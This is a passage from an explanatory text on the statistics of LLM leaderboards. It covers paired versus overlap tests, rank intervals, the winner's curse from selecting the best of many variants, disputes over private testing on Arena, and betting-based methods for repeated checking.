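The defence looks good at the typical correlation of 0.5. But these figures were calculated, not measured on real leaderboards, and the calculation assumes that the standard errors are right.

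If the standard errors are too small, the protection shrinks or disappears. When the 1,000 questions came in 100 related groups of ten, the standard error of the gap between A and B was 1.53 times as large as the simple formula suggested. If the simple error bars just touched, the gap would then have a true z of 3.92 / 1.53 = 2.56 and a p-value of about 0.011, which is low enough to cover comparisons among three models instead of 34. If the factor were 1.88, as for single scores on MGSM, the p-value would be 0.037, which is too high to cover even a second comparison. Error bars that show only run-to-run noise can push the rule's false positive rate above 5% even for a single pair.

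The rule's strictness also doesn't depend on the number of models. It requires the same 5.6-point gap between A and B whether the chart shows only those two or 30 others as well. For ten models, Bonferroni would require only 4.6 points.

### Reanalyses of public leaderboards

For real leaderboards, Kotawala sets a target of an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one. Meeting it requires a z of at least 2.80, compared with 1.96 for significance. The number of questions in the benchmark divided by the number needed to meet the target is (z / 2.80)². For a result with a z of 1.96, this ratio is 0.49, so the benchmark has about half the questions it needs. A and B, with a paired z of 2.81, barely meet the target.

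Of Kotawala's 40 pairs of small open models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 fall short.

| Gap between the models | Pairs | Pairs below the target |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine pairs of neighbours fall short, including ultiima-72B-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, whose difference is still significant (p = 0.007). A Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons leaves the MMLU-Pro count at four, while a correction for 40 comparisons raises the first count from 11 to 14.

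MMLU-Pro looks better when we count significant differences. Six of the nine differences are significant under McNemar's test, and five remain so after a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs in the top ten. The overlap rule finds only three. It misses calme-3.2-78b's lead over calme-3.1-78b and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B's lead over ultiima-72B-v1.5. Both pairs have correlations of about 0.9, and at that level the rule is far stricter than 45 comparisons require. All these counts treat the questions as unrelated, although subject differences weaken some of the leads.

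Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, taken from Meta's Llama 3 report. Only the total scores were public. Chandrahas therefore rebuilt a list of right and wrong answers to match each total, compared all 36 pairs with an unpaired test and applied Holm's method. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 1.3 points.
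- Llama 3 70B led Nemotron-4 340B by 1.0 points.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points.

All three have the same adjusted p-value, 0.065. Holm's method stops at the first comparison that fails, so later comparisons can't have a smaller adjusted p-value than that one.

Chandrahas calls three an upper bound because a paired test would probably find more differences. The true count may well be zero. Before correction, unpaired z-tests on the published scores give p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the paired p-values would all be about 0.002 or less, and all three leads would remain significant after Holm's correction.

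Among neighbouring models, only the same three pairs have overlapping 95% intervals. The overlap rule therefore gives the same results as the corrected unpaired test here, but both may be missing three real differences.

### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

Arena works out its rank spreads from overlapping score intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, use paired tests instead. They test every pair in both directions, apply Holm's method and count the significant results:

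best rank of M = 1 + the number of models significantly better than M

worst rank of M = K − the number of models significantly worse than M

The choice of test can greatly affect how precisely models are ranked. Suppose models A, B and C scored 74%, 70% and 66%, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Paired tests then show significant differences between all three pairs, even after Holm's correction, so each model has only one possible rank. For the same scores, Arena's formulas gave possible ranks of 1 to 2 for A, 1 to 3 for B and 2 to 3 for C.

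The size of the correction depends on how many models' ranks the intervals must cover at once. For one model chosen in advance, the analyst corrects only for that model's comparisons with the others. To cover all K models' ranks at once, the analyst corrects for all K(K − 1) one-sided tests, which gives wider intervals. A reader who picks out the top model after seeing the leaderboard needs the wider intervals.

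Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 15 models that had answered MMLU questions under 100 wordings of the prompt. They took 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, which gave 570,000 answers per model. They calculated one-model-at-a-time rank intervals in three ways.

| What counts as one observation | Observations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 570,000 | Every model has its own rank |
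| Each prompt wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | Nearly as clear |
| Each subject, averaged over its questions and prompts | 57 | Many intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth |

The average gap between any two models is the same in all three analyses, and only its estimated uncertainty changes. When Neuhof and Benjamini used 57 prompt wordings instead of 100, the ranking stayed clear, so the small number of subjects doesn't explain the overlaps. The models' relative strengths vary more from subject to subject than from prompt to prompt. The clear ranking in the first row applies to these questions and prompts. Anyone predicting the order on a new subject needs the last row.

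How clearly the models separate also varies by subject. Several groups of models separate in clinical knowledge, but almost all 15 tie in virology. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), by the same two researchers, reports a similar contrast between high-school macroeconomics, where groups separate, and abstract algebra, where none do. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could be in the top three. With only 100 questions per subject, many of these ties may reflect low statistical power rather than equal ability.

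### Why the top score is usually too high

Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours models that were lucky as well as good. This effect, known as the winner's curse, inflates the top score even if each score is an unbiased estimate.

Imagine that a company trains 27 variants of a model, tests them all on the same 1,000 questions and publishes only the best score. All 27 have a true accuracy of 70%, so each score has a standard error of 1.45 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If the variants' scores have a correlation of ρ, part of their luck is shared and gives the company nothing to choose from. The average inflation is then

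2.0 × √(1 − ρ) × 1.45 points

The next table gives the results over many repetitions of this experiment, calculated from the normal distribution.

| Variants tested | Correlation between variants | Average inflation of the published score | Chance that its 95% interval lies entirely above the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 27 | 0.9 | 0.9 points | 8% |
| 27 | 0.5 | 2.0 points | 24% |
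| 27 | 0 | 2.9 points | 50% |

Adding questions reduces the inflation, but the last column stays the same because the interval shrinks at the same rate. The ordinary interval accounts only for chance variation in a single model's score, without adjusting for the selection of the luckiest of 27 models.

Picking the best variant also distorts comparisons with other companies' models. Suppose another company submits a single model, also with a true accuracy of 70%, and all the correlations are 0.5. A paired test would wrongly find the selected variant significantly better in about 24% of repetitions, instead of 2.5%. The overlap rule would do so in only about 0.1%, so its strictness is useful here if the standard errors are right.

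Public leaderboards are subject to the winner's curse even without secret testing, because they also pick a winner from many entries. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had attempted 500 tasks and two shared the lead with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, re-ranked all the entries and recorded how far the winner's score in each draw exceeded the same entry's score on the full set. After rescaling to 500 tasks, they estimated the inflation at 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates of the top score's inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

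To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The average error in the top score was 2.38 points without their correction and 0.73 with it.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and Xu and colleagues note that seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Their small size alone doesn't make those seven records doubtful, because the previous record was also partly due to luck, and some of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. Xu and colleagues' rank intervals are stronger evidence of uncertainty, since they put 13 entries in the leading tier.

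*The Leaderboard Lottery* reports similar uncertainty for data modelled on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Depending on the benchmark, the top-scoring model was truly the best in 0 to 58% of redraws, and 8 to 35 models could plausibly be the best. But when so many models are nearly equal, a user may lose very little by choosing the wrong one.

### Private variants on Arena

The figure of 27 variants comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers monitored Arena from January to March 2025 and found that Meta had privately tested that many there before it released Llama 4. Google had tested 10. Companies could test several variants and publish only the best score. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena, as they acknowledge.

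The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of roughly ± 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two intervals overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that submits two identical copies and publishes the higher score gains about 6 points on average from this noise, with margins of that size.

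Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree widely about how much a company could gain by testing many variants and picking the best. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread. The note adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and finding a variant that is truly better is a legitimate use of a benchmark.

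LMArena's figure is consistent with its published error bars. In the March 2026 table, gpt-5.4-high had a margin of ± 8 points from 5,570 votes. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error with 3,000 votes would be about 5.6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants would then gain about 12 points by chance, and the best of 27 about 11. With margins of ± 21 points, as in Cohere's experiment, the best of 27 would gain more than 20.

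Votes collected after release reduce the effect of luck in the earlier votes. If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release. If the score weights all votes equally, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 from the private test would reduce an 11-point inflation to about 7 points. Discarding the private votes would remove the inflation. Neither fix works for a benchmark with fixed questions, because the company selected its variant on the same questions that produce the published score.

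### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

Outsiders seldom know how many variants a company tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many it could have tested before its lead over a rival would stop being significant. They calculate the chance that the best of k variants, all exactly as good as the rival, would lead by at least the observed gap. The answer depends on how similar the variants are. If each variant has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival, 27 variants need the same significance cut-off as 5 to 19 independent ones, across the range of similarities they consider.

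The similarity is hard to estimate even with full data. For five versions of a small model from Alibaba, the correlation was 0.90 across all the individual questions but 0.46 for the score that mattered, the equally weighted average of two benchmarks. The smaller benchmark, with 1,319 questions, contributed 91% of that average's variance, and the five versions agreed much less on it. When Yang and Chen treated the larger benchmark's subjects as the random sample, the correlation rose to 0.92.

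They then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant, even before adjusting for hidden variants. This is unsurprising because the 395 models had closely spaced scores, and it provides little evidence about larger gaps.

Of the three significant leads, the one at the top of the board had a z of 2.61. With 27 hidden variants, it would remain significant only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 once Yang and Chen allow for the uncertainty in their other estimates. A lead on the second version of the board, with a z of 3.01, remained significant at an assumed correlation of 0.56. These calculations are not evidence that the companies involved tested hidden variants.

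### Checking a leaderboard as it grows

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single check, made after a number of questions chosen in advance. If a tester checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as two models' intervals no longer overlap, each check adds another chance of a false positive.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions. They calculated rank intervals at 200 evenly spaced points in each run, using a 5% level and Holm's correction. At least one interval was wrong at some point in 30% of runs with the exact McNemar test and in 51% with the paired z-test. With a single planned check, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

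Methods that allow unlimited checking are based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on which of two models will win each disagreement. If the models are equally accurate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. The tester can therefore look after every question and declare a difference once the money reaches 20. In Kotawala's version, after b wins for one model and c for the other, the gambler has

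the average of θᵇ(1 − θ)ᶜ / 0.5ᵇ⁺ᶜ

where θ is the first model's chance of winning a disagreement, and the average covers values from 0.01 to 0.99, except 0.5. With A's 122 wins and B's 82, the gambler finishes with about 4.5 units. The evidence that gave a p-value of 0.005 in one planned test is too weak for a tester who was free to stop at any time, unless the money had passed 20 earlier.

Kotawala calculates that continuous checking on MMLU-Pro multiplies the number of questions needed to meet the resolution target by 2.15. This is equivalent to raising the cut-off for z from 1.96 to about 3.3. Reflection-70B's lead over Arcee-Blitz then misses the target, bringing the number of pairs that miss it to five out of nine. But by the formula above, the gambler would finish with nearly 80 units for that pair, so the lead would still be significant if the questions were unrelated.

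Khosravi and Huo extend the idea to whole rankings. Their method starts with every possible order of the models, including orders with ties, and drops an order once the average winnings of the gamblers who bet against it reach 20. It reports only what all the remaining orders have in common. In the simulation with six equal models, its report contained a false statement in 1.6% of runs. Eight models have 545,835 possible orders, so for larger leaderboards they avoid listing them all. They find the same confirmed differences by integer programming, or use a shortcut that may confirm fewer.

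The method requires a complete list of models at the start, but public leaderboards keep adding new ones. An eleventh model adds ten pairs to the original 45, so a correction for 45 is no longer enough. A leaderboard's maintainers could set a maximum number of models in advance and correct for all the pairs that number allows. They could also divide the 5% into shrinking shares, with half for the original pairs, a quarter for the pairs from the first new model, an eighth for those from the next, and so on. The total would never exceed 5%, but models added late would need very large leads to count as different.
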